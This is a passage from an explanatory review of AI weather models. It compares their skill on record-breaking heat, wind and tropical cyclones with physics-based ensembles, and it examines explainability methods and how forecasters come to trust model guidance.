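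The choice of reference data is one possible reason HRES did better than the AI models on record-breaking events. Zhang and colleagues mostly scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which HRES starts. This is standard practice, but they selected the records from ERA5, and the operational analysis was slightly less extreme on those records, which may have made them easier for HRES to predict. However, HRES still did better when they scored it and two AI models against the operational analysis.

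Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison on a coarser grid and used the same reference for every model. Two days ahead, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when it was the operational analysis. The ranking for temperature therefore depends on which estimate of past weather is used as the reference. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference, so the original finding on wind has held up better.

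#### Ensembles against ensembles

Wessel and colleagues compared only ensembles, so that the forecasts would be of the same kind. They tested how well two AI ensembles from Google (WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen) and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also tested a statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble, because weather services rarely use raw model output. The correction uses earlier forecasts to estimate how far the ensemble tends to be off at each location.

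| Ensemble | Records above every member | Records observed per 100 forecast | Brier score for records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based, raw | 39–45% | 148 | Reference |
| Physics-based, corrected | 9–16% | 72 | 14% lower |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 97 | 24% lower |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 95 | 21% lower |

The ranges cover different lead times, and the other two columns are for forecasts three days ahead. For about four in ten records, every member of the raw physics-based ensemble was too cool, so a forecaster using only that ensemble would have seen no sign of the record. The AI ensembles missed far fewer records in this way, and they forecast about as many records as occurred.

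However, statistically correcting the physics-based ensemble cut its misses as much as switching to AI did. This was partly because the corrected ensemble forecast records too often, with only 72 occurring for every 100 it forecast. A system can lower the share of records above every member by raising more false alarms, so that share doesn't show which ensemble is best. The Brier score penalises false alarms, and both AI ensembles still scored better on it than the corrected physics-based one.

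Even with a perfect ensemble, some records would exceed the forecasts of all its members. With 50 members, the outcome should exceed all of them in about one case in 51, and more often among cases selected because a record was broken. The AI ensembles had slightly more members, 56 and 64, which gave them a small advantage on this measure, but the differences in the table are too large for ensemble size to be the main reason.

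Both kinds of model did worse against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though the AI ensembles still did better than the physics-based one. At the stations, 62–63% of records were above every member of the physics-based ensemble, and 50–52% were above every member of the AI ensembles. This is probably partly because a model forecasts one value for an entire grid cell, while a station measures the temperature in one place.

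The results also depend on the reference dataset. ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one on every proper score when judged against the analysis. Their advantage was inconsistent against ERA5, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues consider the analysis more reliable because it is newer and more detailed, and they cite the station results as support. But both AI ensembles had trained partly on this analysis, so they may have learned its peculiarities as well as real weather patterns.

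#### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses?

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind and tested four AI ensembles. Their main score penalises errors only in the part of the forecast beyond the old record, but it covers every occasion, whether or not a record fell, so it counts both misses and false alarms. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble on heat and 34–41% better on cold. On wind, three of them scored 16–19% better and the fourth, a small version of WeatherGen's underlying model, scored 29% worse. These differences shrank at longer lead times, and the gain on heat was only 2–10% ten days ahead.

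For heat, much of the AI ensembles' gain came from occasions when no record was broken. With the old record as the threshold, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from assigning less probability to records that were not broken. At the most demanding threshold, three of the four AI ensembles did worse than the physics-based ensemble on the few heat records that were broken, and their better overall scores came from the other occasions. For cold, all four did better than the physics-based ensemble on the most extreme records that were broken.

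Fewer false alarms are valuable to an agency setting a warning threshold. But if the agency mainly fears a heatwave arriving without a warning, a better overall score is not enough, and it should check how the model did on the days when heatwaves occurred.

The two October preprints seem to conflict on the direction of the physics-based ensemble's errors. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast heat records too rarely, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast the most extreme ones more than eight times too often. They used different thresholds and reference data, and the eightfold figure is a weak basis for choosing a model because it depends on just 28 cases.

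Neither side's evidence settles the general question. Zhang and colleagues tested models that produce a single forecast, which Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University described to Tandon as an "older generation". They said in a May 2026 talk that an evaluation of ensembles was under way. Wessel and colleagues covered one year and one variable, and ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its ensemble. Temperature is also an easy case, because it varies smoothly from place to place and provides large samples. For record heat, the current evidence favours AI ensembles over the raw physics-based one. None of these studies tested extreme rainfall, which causes many floods, so they do not show that AI ensembles would do as well there.

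### Tropical cyclones: the right place, the wrong strength

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI forecast the extremes?*, tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength, 125 of them in 2021–2023 and 53 in 2025. The group includes researchers at the insurer AXA. For each storm, they started a 15-day forecast shortly before the first recorded wind observation and used the ensemble to estimate how likely the storm was to be at each location. A model scored well if it gave a high probability to the places where the storm went.

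In 2025, FGN, the AI ensemble model underlying WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 90% of the storms compared. In the earlier years, the best AI ensemble, GenCast, beat it on 68%.

At short and medium lead times in 2025, both AI ensembles underestimated the strongest winds, while the peak winds of the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The AI ensembles also had calibration errors. An emergency manager could therefore get a good idea from them of which stretch of coast to evacuate but still underestimate the wind there.

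ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones, so a model that reproduces it faithfully will make storms too weak even if it has trained on thousands of them. Weak winds in the forecasts therefore don't necessarily mean that the models can't go beyond their training data. Later training on the operational analysis did not remove the bias, but the models got the relationship between wind and pressure about right, which suggests that they had learned something about the structure of storms, if not their full strength. In such a case, better training data may help more than additional rare events.

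The test does not measure false alarms, because Chalumeau and colleagues chose only storms known to have formed. A model that predicted cyclones everywhere would not have scored worse for the ones that never formed. The comparison of locations also left out storms that too few ensemble members had produced, which reduced the 2025 sample from 53 to 41. The excluded storms may well include some of the worst failures.

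### Why a failing forecast can look normal

A forecast of 37°C looks the same whether the measurements support it or the model can't predict anything higher. An AI model learns to produce a plausible weather map from whatever measurements it receives. If it has a soft cap on temperature, its forecast before an unprecedented heatwave will resemble its forecast before an ordinary hot day, and the reader will have no reason to doubt it.

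An ensemble helps only if its members don't share the fault. If the same cap keeps all 50 members below dangerous temperatures, the forecast probability of dangerous heat is zero, and no warning threshold, however low, will produce a warning. The spread will also be narrow, which forecasters usually take as a sign of confidence. Until the heat arrives, the lack of a warning looks the same as it does on days when none is needed.

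Zhang and colleagues found that the AI models they tested tended to be wrong about the same records, perhaps because they had learned from the same data. Agreement among several AI models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

Physics-based ensembles can also be confidently wrong. In July 2022, London broke its temperature record for the time of year by a wide margin. Wessel and colleagues show that the physics-based and AI ensembles gave similar forecasts four and a half days ahead. The physics-based ensemble then narrowed around a temperature that was too low, and at both 36 and 12 hours before the peak, all its members were below the observed temperature. The AI ensembles, particularly WeatherGen, still gave substantial probability to values near the observed one. Although anyone can read the physics-based ensemble's equations, a forecaster who trusted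 it because its members agreed would have been misled.

Uncertainty grows differently in AI models than in the real atmosphere, where tiny disturbances grow very quickly, which is known as the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, show that AI models lack this effect. When they ran Pangu-Weather in 24-hour steps, small differences in the starting conditions grew slowly and the forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. In one-hour steps, the differences grew much faster, as they do in a physics-based model, but the forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. They attribute both the good forecasts and the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small, fast processes.

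This finding shows that a narrow spread may mean something different in an AI ensemble than in a physics-based one, so a forecaster used to reading physics-based ensembles can't assume that the same habits will work. It doesn't show that every AI ensemble is overconfident. With larger starting errors, the AI and physics-based models behaved much alike, and the newest AI ensembles get their spread in other ways, such as random changes that they learn during training. The tests of heat in 2022 found that their spread was about right on average.

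Software could try to flag conditions outside the range of the training data, but it would sometimes flag forecasts that were right and miss others that were wrong. As Van Velthoven and colleagues note, a new record in one place may resemble weather in the training data from elsewhere, and the atmosphere can be in an unfamiliar state without breaking any record. Zhang and colleagues recommend running physics-based and AI models side by side. A large disagreement between them gives the forecaster a reason to look more closely, though it doesn't show which is right.

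### Removing storms from the training data

Researchers can test how a model handles unprecedented events by leaving past events out of its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI model from Nvidia, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example.

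Sun and colleagues trained one version of a weather model on all the weather in ERA5 from 1979 to 2015. For another, they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 to 5, the three highest classes of the hurricane scale, and for others they removed such storms only from the North Atlantic or only from the western Pacific. They tested all the versions on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The version trained without any Category 3 to 5 cyclones could not forecast these storms accurately, even though its training data included weaker ones.

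All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather, so an agency choosing between them on that accuracy alone could not have told which one missed the strongest storms. Because the versions differed only in their training data, this is the clearest evidence that good everyday performance doesn't carry over to disasters.

Where the missing storms had formed also mattered. A model trained without strong cyclones from one ocean basin, but with those from another, showed promise in forecasting the ones it had missed. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that AI models can transfer what they learn between regions. Their later work on Dubai's extreme rainfall of 2024 is consistent with this, as GraphCast forecast the rain well even though it was unprecedented there. Zhang and colleagues summarise the explanation by saying that a model may be able to handle an event that is new to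 one region if it resembles past extremes in others.

The two results are consistent if a model's performance depends on whether its training data include similar weather from anywhere in the world, rather than on whether an event breaks a local record. That would also help explain why AI ensembles did well on the heat records of 2022. Many of those records were new for one place and month, but the same temperatures and weather patterns may have occurred elsewhere in the training data. An event unlike any other in the world would be harder to forecast. In a press release carried by Smart Cities Dive (2026), Pedram Hassanzadeh says that a model is unlikely to predict a gray swan reliably if its training data contain none, and notes that these data typically cover only about 40 years.

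FourCastNet is an older model that gives a single forecast, so the newest ensembles may not fail in the same way. Wessel and colleagues recommend more experiments that remove extreme events from the training data and retrain the models. For a landmark disaster such as the 2021 North American heatwave, researchers could remove the event and any close equivalents, retrain the model from scratch, and start a forecast from the conditions a few days before the heat. They could then compare the result with the forecast of a model trained on all the data.

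If researchers remove only the disaster itself from the training data, the model may still learn from a very similar event, and the test will be too easy. Removing too much may make the model worse at predicting ordinary weather. Sun and colleagues could rule out this second problem because global accuracy stayed about the same. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes another way to choose what to remove. Its model generates possible rainstorms rather than forecasts, and its training data excluded all 96 periods with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. A random split would have left similarly extreme storms in both the training and test data.

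If the retrained model forecasts the disaster nearly as well as the full model does, the full model's success was not due only to having trained on that event. If it fails, the forecast depended on examples of this kind, and an agency should be wary where the training data have none. An agency could not learn either of these things from ordinary forecast scores.

A good result would still leave the miss rate largely unknown. If a model passed the test on all 20 withheld disasters, its true miss rate on such events could be as high as 14%, or higher if the researchers had picked disasters that were easy to forecast. The retrained model would also have to forecast many quiet periods, because a test on disasters alone doesn't measure false alarms. The model the agency uses has trained on the landmark disasters, so it may handle the next one better than the retrained model would. A failure in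 the test therefore shows that a model can miss a kind of event when its training data has no examples of it, but not that the model in service will miss the next such event.

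## What can be explained about a model's output

Suppose a flood model gives a 60% chance that a river will overflow tomorrow, which the forecaster on duty finds surprisingly high. She may have four questions, each of which needs a different method to answer: which measurements raised the figure, whether the forecast makes physical sense, whether the model was trained on similar weather, and how uncertain the estimate is.

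| Question | Method | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | Attribution, which divides the forecast among the inputs | Whether the model is right to use them that way |
| Is the forecast physically plausible? | Tests of whether wind, pressure and temperature fit together | Whether this weather will happen |
| Has the model trained on similar cases? | A search for similar past cases | Which similarities matter |
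| How sure is the model? | A calibrated probability | Why the forecast is uncertain |

Developers can also search inside the network for parts that correspond to something recognisable, such as a cyclone. An agency can instead choose a model simple enough to understand without a separate explanation.

### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

SHAP, a well-known attribution method, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the rise in the forecast. *Applications of Explainable artificial intelligence in Earth system science* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reviews attribution methods, including SHAP.

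Suppose the flood model gives 5% with neither input known, 30% with rainfall only, 10% with soil moisture only and 60% with both. Rainfall adds 25 points if the model receives it first, but 50 if the model already has the soil moisture. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

| Order | Credit to rainfall | Credit to soil moisture |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall first | 30 − 5 = 25 | 60 − 30 = 30 |
| Soil moisture first | 60 − 10 = 50 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
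| **Average** | **37.5** | **17.5** |

The two credits add up to 55 points, the full rise from 5% to 60%. With n inputs, the credit for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is any group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's forecast given only the inputs in S. The sum runs over all such groups. Twenty inputs form about a million groups, so software usually estimates the credits.

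Other methods give different figures for the same forecast. If the forecaster hides one input at a time, hiding rainfall lowers the forecast by 50 points and hiding soil moisture lowers it by 30. These add up to 80 points, more than the whole rise, because heavy rain on wet ground has a joint effect of 25 points, which this method counts twice. SHAP splits the joint effect equally between the two inputs. Permutation importance, another method in the review, shuffles one variable among past cases and measures how much the model's errors grow. This shows how much that variable affects the model's accuracy in general, which may differ from its effect on tonight's forecast.

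SHAP can give two different rankings for one forecast. The model can't run without a rainfall value, so when SHAP leaves rainfall out, the software fills the gap with values from past days. Suppose the figures above came from days picked at random. If the software instead picked only days that resemble tonight in the input it does have, the forecast might be 45% with soil moisture only and 35% with rainfall only, because wet ground and heavy rain often occur together. Rainfall would then get 22.5 points and soil moisture 32.5, so soil moisture would now rank as the main reason for the forecast, although the model and the weather haven't changed.

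All these figures describe the model's behaviour rather than the river's. A credit of 17.5 for soil moisture doesn't mean that draining the fields would cut the risk by 17.5 points, and the credits would still add up to 55 if the true chance of a flood were 10%. If the model had learned from faulty records that floods follow gauge failures, SHAP would correctly give a broken gauge a large credit. The developer could use this to repair the model, but a resident who thought it explained how floods happen would be misled.

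### Heatmaps of radar images

For a model that takes radar images as input, attribution methods produce a heatmap, often called a saliency map, showing how much credit each pixel gets for the output. *Explainable AI-Based Interface System for Weather Forecasting Model* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested such maps on a South Korean rainfall model. The model takes seven radar images, ten minutes apart, and predicts whether each location will have no rain, light rain or heavy rain for the next one to six hours.

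An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model produced its output. Kim and colleagues compared several explanation methods by removing the parts of the image that each method ranked most important, then the next most important, and measuring how quickly the forecasts got worse. If a method is faithful, forecast accuracy should fall steeply at the start. The methods gave different curves, so they must have ranked the pixels differently. Accuracy fell most steeply with integrated gradients, a method that gradually turns a blank image into the real one and adds up each pixel's effect on the output along the way.

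This test only ranks methods by faithfulness, so the best one may still be poor. An image with holes is also unlike the training data, so the holes themselves may cause some of the fall. Another test is to scramble the model's weights and draw the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it reflects the radar image rather than what the model has learned.

Outside experts then examined heatmaps for three storms. For a storm on the monsoon front, the highest values lay along the edge of the radar's range, probably because the rain was coming in from beyond it. Kim and colleagues call this an artefact, but the heatmap may still have been faithful, since the model could detect the approaching rain only at the edge of the image. For one cyclone, the heatmap seemed to highlight fragments of rain cloud that were about to disappear. For another, it highlighted a mountain range where moist air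 from two seas met and rose. But the researchers had chosen cases with recognisable weather patterns to compare with the heatmaps, so two matches in three cases are weak evidence that the model generally relies on sound physics.

The heatmaps were more useful when the researchers averaged 75 of them, which showed that the model effectively used data from within about 150 km of each location. If rain clouds move at up to 60 km an hour, rain that is three hours away may still be outside that range. Kim and colleagues conclude that the model's forecasts may be guesses at three hours and beyond, which forecasters can take into account without looking at a heatmap.

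### Similar cases and stated confidence

A forecaster can check whether a model has seen similar weather by searching its training data for the most similar cases. The results depend on what counts as similar. Two days with the same rainfall may differ in how wet the ground was, and the past cases don't show whether the model treats that difference correctly.

Kim and colleagues also showed how well the model had performed in similar weather. Their software classifies the current weather as one of five rainfall types, such as a monsoon front or an isolated thunderstorm, and displays the model's past scores for that type. The model did best on one-hour forecasts for inland cyclones, but the data used to classify the weather contained only 24 examples of them (compared with 280 of the most common type), too few to prove much.

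Kim and colleagues also corrected the model's stated confidence, which was too high. The correction divides the network's raw scores by a number before converting them into probabilities. If the scores for heavy, light and no rain are 4, 1 and 0, the usual conversion gives heavy rain 94%. Dividing the scores by 2 first lowers that to 74%, and heavy rain is still the most likely outcome. They used a version that learns a separate divisor for each pixel. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 32 percentage points to 0.3 at six hours, but only from 23 to 17 at four hours.

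Calibration alone doesn't make the model useful for warnings. Its F1 score for heavy rain was 0.60 for forecasts one hour ahead but only 0.13 for those six hours ahead. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model catches most events and raises few false alarms.

### Models simple enough to read

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining opaque models and use interpretable ones instead. Her main argument is that no separate explanation can be completely faithful to a model, because an explanation that reproduced the model's calculations exactly would be the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are.

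A readable flood model might give two points if forecast rain exceeds 50 mm, two if the river is above three metres and one if the ground is saturated, and issue a warning at three points or more. A mayor can check the sum by hand, and a hydrologist can dispute the 50 mm threshold.

Huang and colleagues take the common view that readable models typically perform worse. Rudin disputes this as a general rule, especially when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful variables. Each may be right about a different part of the warning chain. Rainfall, soil moisture and river level are the kind of variables Rudin means, but a global weather model takes in millions of numbers, and no one has produced a points table that can forecast the weather a week ahead.

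An agency can measure how much using a readable model would add to its total cost. In the earlier flood example, a model that caught 90% of floods, with false alarms on 5% of flood-free occasions, had a total cost of 107. A readable model that caught 85% with the same false alarm rate would have a total cost of 126. The difference of 19 is slightly less than the loss from one unwarned flood in 1,000 occasions. Some agencies might accept that increase in exchange for a rule everyone can check. If the readable model did as well as the opaque one, there would be little reason to choose the opaque one.

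A readable rule can also use an opaque forecast as its input. If the 50 mm in the points table comes from an AI weather model, people can see how the rule led to the decision to warn but not how the model produced the rainfall forecast.

### Does the forecast obey physics?

Some checks need only the forecast. Away from the equator, large-scale winds blow roughly along lines of equal pressure, and faster where the pressure changes more steeply. Meteorologists call this geostrophic balance. A forecaster can calculate the wind implied by the pressure map and compare it with the model's forecast wind. If the forecast shows a deep low-pressure system but no strong wind around it, something in the forecast is wrong.

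Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *PhysMetrics.Weather*, combine nine such measures. One tracks the total mass of dry air, which should stay the same throughout a forecast. Others check whether energy and water stay consistent, whether fine detail fades, and whether wind, pressure and temperature fit together. Real air departs from the ideal balances, particularly in storms, so a model that obeyed them perfectly would be unrealistic. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore compare the size of a model's departures with those in a reanalysis.

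Models can fail such tests in opposite directions. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports that most models trained on squared error lose energy, which is consistent with their overly smooth forecasts, while a model trained on a probabilistic score gains energy. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) applies four physical tests to Bris, a regional AI model, but cautions that they are not a complete check.

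Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested how variables in AI weather models affect each other. They ran four models for 30 days, until the forecasts no longer resembled the real weather. For the next 30 days, they overwrote one variable, such as temperature or wind, with its true values every six hours. If a model has learned how temperature and wind are related, correcting one should also improve the other. By their measure, the variables they had not overwritten improved by 52.2% for Prithvi WxC, 46.2% for Aurora, 42.6% for FourCastNet and 20.5% for GraphCast.

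Inserting true temperatures at all 37 of GraphCast's levels made its errors grow out of control. Leaving out the 11 highest levels solved the problem. The ranking of the models is less certain than it looks from the percentages, because the models received the corrections at different numbers of levels and one used a different reanalysis. Forecasters also don't issue warnings from 60-day runs. The instability still matters because correct data made the forecast worse, and an ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed it.

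In *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) studied how physical balance develops inside a network. An AI model processes the weather in a series of blocks, 16 in GraphCast and 48 in Aurora. After each block, they converted the network's internal numbers into an ordinary weather map of the forecast at that point. In all three models they examined, large weather systems were in balance throughout, while smaller ones came closer to balance with each block. The models also tended to settle the large-scale pattern first and add the detail later.

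A forecast can pass every physical test and still be wrong. A model can put a storm in the wrong place with wind and pressure that match perfectly, and a forecaster who checks that match may then trust the forecast too much.

### Searching inside the network

GraphCast represents the weather at each of 40,962 points on the globe as a list of 512 numbers, and a single number rarely corresponds to anything a meteorologist would recognise. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few patterns called features. The version they examined most closely had 4,096 features but could use only 32 at each point on the globe.

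One feature was active mainly where there were tropical cyclones. Its F1 score for identifying them was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best of the original 512 numbers. Two other features rose and fell with Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs.

To find out how much of this the model had learned, MacMillan and Ouellette repeated the analysis on a GraphCast with random weights. Many of its features also had daily and seasonal rhythms, so a feature's rhythm can come from the input data rather than training. But the trained model's features matched weather patterns much more closely.

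The researchers then altered the cyclone feature while GraphCast was forecasting Hurricane Ida of 2021. Strengthening the feature made the storm stronger, and weakening it made the storm weaker. With moderate changes, the storm kept roughly the same path, and its wind and pressure remained consistent with each other. With the largest increase, 50%, it grew in a way no real storm could. This is better evidence than a match on a map, because changing the feature changed the forecast.

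#### Different runs find different features

Monitoring a single cyclone feature would be difficult because the features an autoencoder produces depend on its random starting point. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, changing only that starting point. Each produced a different set of features, and the F1 score of the best cyclone feature ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. Its lead over the second-best feature also varied, from large in one set to almost nothing in another.

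The general arrangement was the same every time, with several features sharing the information about a cyclone's position, strength and pressure. Liu and colleagues suggest describing the model at that level instead of naming single features. Even the best feature was a poor early indicator. It was weak and patchy in the early days of Hurricane Dorian in 2019 and matched the storm closely only once Dorian had become powerful.

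#### Important but meaningless, meaningful but unhelpful

Some of GraphCast's features stay at the same points of its internal grid whatever the weather. When Gu and Last (2026) removed one of them in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, the error in GraphCast's two-day forecasts of a standard measure of the large-scale weather pattern rose by 19%. Removing another feature that covered a similar area had almost no effect. A list of GraphCast's recognisable features would therefore leave out something its forecasts depend on.

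Gu and Last also tried to use features to correct GraphCast's known tendency to make rapidly strengthening cyclones too weak. They picked one feature associated with convection, the rising of warm, moist air, and another associated with rotation near the surface. Suppressing either one weakened the predicted storms, raising their central pressure by 2 to 3 hectopascals (hPa), while suppressing unrelated features that were active about as often changed almost nothing. When they amplified the convection feature by the best amount for each of seven storms, the median error in central pressure fell by 51%.

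But they could find the best amount only after the storm. When they set it using the other six storms, the median error with the convection feature was 7.4 hPa, worse than the 6.4 hPa of the unaltered forecast. The rotation feature still cut the error to 2.5 hPa. A simple statistical correction, which adds the average error of the other storms and requires no knowledge of the network, cut it to 2.3 hPa.

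Gu and Last scored all of this against ERA5, which puts the central pressure of these seven storms more than 40 hPa above the best measurements, so all the corrections are small compared with the error in the reference data. Gu and Last also point out that their labels are only statistical associations. A "convection" feature is active where convection is strong, but that doesn't show the network uses it to calculate convection.

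### What explanations do for their users

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Weather and Climate Prediction*, and Beylich and colleagues assume that opacity reduces trust but don't measure the effect. The two articles on early warning mentioned at the start do the same.

Kim and colleagues asked four forecasters at the Korea Meteorological Administration to compare three versions of a screen. Version A showed only the rainfall prediction. Version B added the model's record by rainfall type, its confidence and a heatmap of its reasoning. Version C simplified the heatmap and added other weather maps. The forecasters rated on a five-point scale whether the explanations were easy to understand, whether they would use them in practice and whether they could trust the prediction.

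The forecasters trusted the prediction more with B and C than with A. The record and the confidence display both raised trust somewhat. But the forecasters found the heatmap hard to understand and thought they were unlikely to use it or the confidence display at work, because they often have to decide quickly.

Four people's ratings can't establish much, and version C mixed explanations with extra weather data. According to the study's summary, explanations increased "decision utility", but the forecasters made no decisions that anyone could score. Their answers are still relevant to the dispute over opacity and track record. The record by rainfall type raised trust, though it shows how well the model has done rather than how it works. The heatmap came closest to showing how the model works, but the forecasters struggled to understand it.

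A larger study, a perspective in *Nature Geoscience*, searched 2.3 million abstracts from 2007 to 2022 and found that 6.1% mentioned explainable AI, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2025), a German research institute that took part. ECMWF's *Unlocking the black box* reports that 25.5% mentioned AI in general. The study also surveyed researchers working on AI for natural hazards. Those who used explanation methods wanted to build trust, learn from their data and improve their systems. Those who didn't use them cited the effort, time and resources required. Developers in natural hazards gave priority to explanations only when paying users or funders required them. The survey does not show whether explanations actually build trust.

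#### More trust or better decisions?

Higher trust is an improvement only if people reserve it for correct predictions. Suppose a forecaster sees 100 predictions, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong, and accepting a wrong one does 20 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. Without explanations, she accepts 70% of both kinds. With one explanation method, she accepts 90% of both kinds. With another, she accepts 90% of the correct predictions but only 40% of the wrong ones.

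| | Predictions accepted | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70 | 24 | 14 | 304 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90 | 8 | 18 | 368 |
| Discriminating explanation | 80 | 8 | 8 | 168 |

Both methods of explanation increase a forecaster's reliance on the model. A survey might well find more trust in the persuasive one, even though it leads to worse decisions than no explanation. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to show forecasters some predictions that later proved wrong and record how the forecasters used them.

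Critics worry that an explanation can make a forecast persuasive even when it is wrong. For example, a heatmap that highlights moist air rising over a mountain range makes the forecast seem well reasoned because it fits what a forecaster learned in training. But the model can use the right part of the map and still predict far too little rain, and the heatmap might look much the same whether or not the prediction is accurate.

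Explanations help developers find faults. Fraunhofer HHI gives the example of false correlations in the training data, and the Korean heatmaps revealed the model's 150 km limit. Developers have weeks to compare an explanation with what happened, and they can change the model to check whether a suspected fault is real. That doesn't show that explanations help forecasters, who have only minutes and don't yet know the outcome. An agency could reasonably require heatmaps during development but keep them off forecasters' screens.

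### Can users check a physics-based model?

Physics-based models are easier to interpret than AI models, but mainly for the people who build them. A developer can find the formula that represents clouds, examine its assumptions and replace it, though Yang and colleagues note that such formulas always deviate somewhat from the real process. Agencies also correct the raw forecasts statistically, so the output a forecaster sees may already be based partly on patterns in past data.

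Forecasters cannot trace a predicted storm back through all of a conventional weather model's calculations, so they check its maps to see whether there is enough moisture, the winds converge and the air is likely to rise. They can do much the same with an AI model that provides those maps, though some provide fewer of them. Of the three AI models that Beylich and colleagues examined, only GraphCast forecasts rainfall.

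Developers can run experiments on both physics-based and AI models. ECMWF tests how its forecasts change when a type of observation is missing, as it would be if a satellite failed. Such tests are quick with AI models, and each of the 60-day runs by Diggikar and colleagues took between half an hour and two hours. But with a physics-based model, a developer can also switch off one known process, such as the release of heat by condensing water, and see what happens to the storm. The nearest equivalent in an AI model is to suppress an internal feature, but nobody can be sure what that feature represents.

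Physics-based models therefore have an advantage when a developer needs to find out why a forecast failed. The advantage is much smaller for a forecaster who has to decide right away whether to trust a forecast. Before London's record heat in July 2022, for example, the physics-based ensemble produced a high-confidence forecast that was wrong.

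## How forecasters and agencies come to rely on a model

Forecasters have to decide how much weight to give a model's forecast even when they can't trace how the model produced it. Some have described in interviews how they decide. The US National Hurricane Center has had to make this decision because an AI model that nobody can fully explain has begun to outperform the center's own forecasts.

### What forecasters want to know about a new model

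For *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024), Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 forecasters from different offices of the US National Weather Service for about 90 minutes each. The forecasters had worked at the service for a median of 16 years.

The forecasters wanted to understand the guidance they used, but they meant different things by that. One said that if a model performed well, a working forecaster didn't need to know what was in it. Another distrusted black boxes and would believe a model only after understanding it and seeing it in action, but added that how it worked mattered less once they trusted it. Several stressed the importance of using a model repeatedly themselves. Over the years, forecasters learn which models do well in which weather and adjust for their usual errors.

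Each forecaster then examined one of two AI prototypes. Nine saw a neural network that predicts what form storms will take, such as a rotating supercell or a long line of storms, and seven saw a model that predicts the chance of large hail. The forecasters read about six aspects of their prototype and said whether each aspect made it seem more or less trustworthy.

| What the forecasters learned about | More trustworthy | No effect | Less trustworthy |
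|---|---|---|---|
| Past performance | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| AI technique | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training data | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Developers | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Trying out the output on a map (storm model) | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Use with a second weather model (storm model) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Input variables (hail model) | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with the official hail outlook (hail model) | 4 | 3 | 0 |

At the start, the forecasters' ratings ranged from 2 to 8 out of 10, and three declined to give one because they knew too little. At the end, the ratings ranged from 3.5 to 9, and most were 7 or higher. One forecaster raised their rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the model before trusting it further.

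The count for past performance was only one forecaster higher than the count for technique, so the counts don't show which matters more. Almost any information raised trust, and everyone received information about both performance and technique. To separate the two, researchers would have to show some forecasters only a model's record and others only how it works. Cains and colleagues also point out that forecasters may act differently on shift than they say in an interview.

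The information forecasters wanted also depended on whether they were learning to use a model or forecasting with it. In a survey before the interviews, at least half called it essential at both stages to know the model's past performance and the ways it fails. Knowing how the output is derived and what data the model was trained on was a priority only while learning. While forecasting, they wanted to compare the model with similar guidance and see how its forecasts changed from one run to the next. One forecaster wanted the method explained in training before the storm season, not on the day.

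### Does AI put forecasters off?

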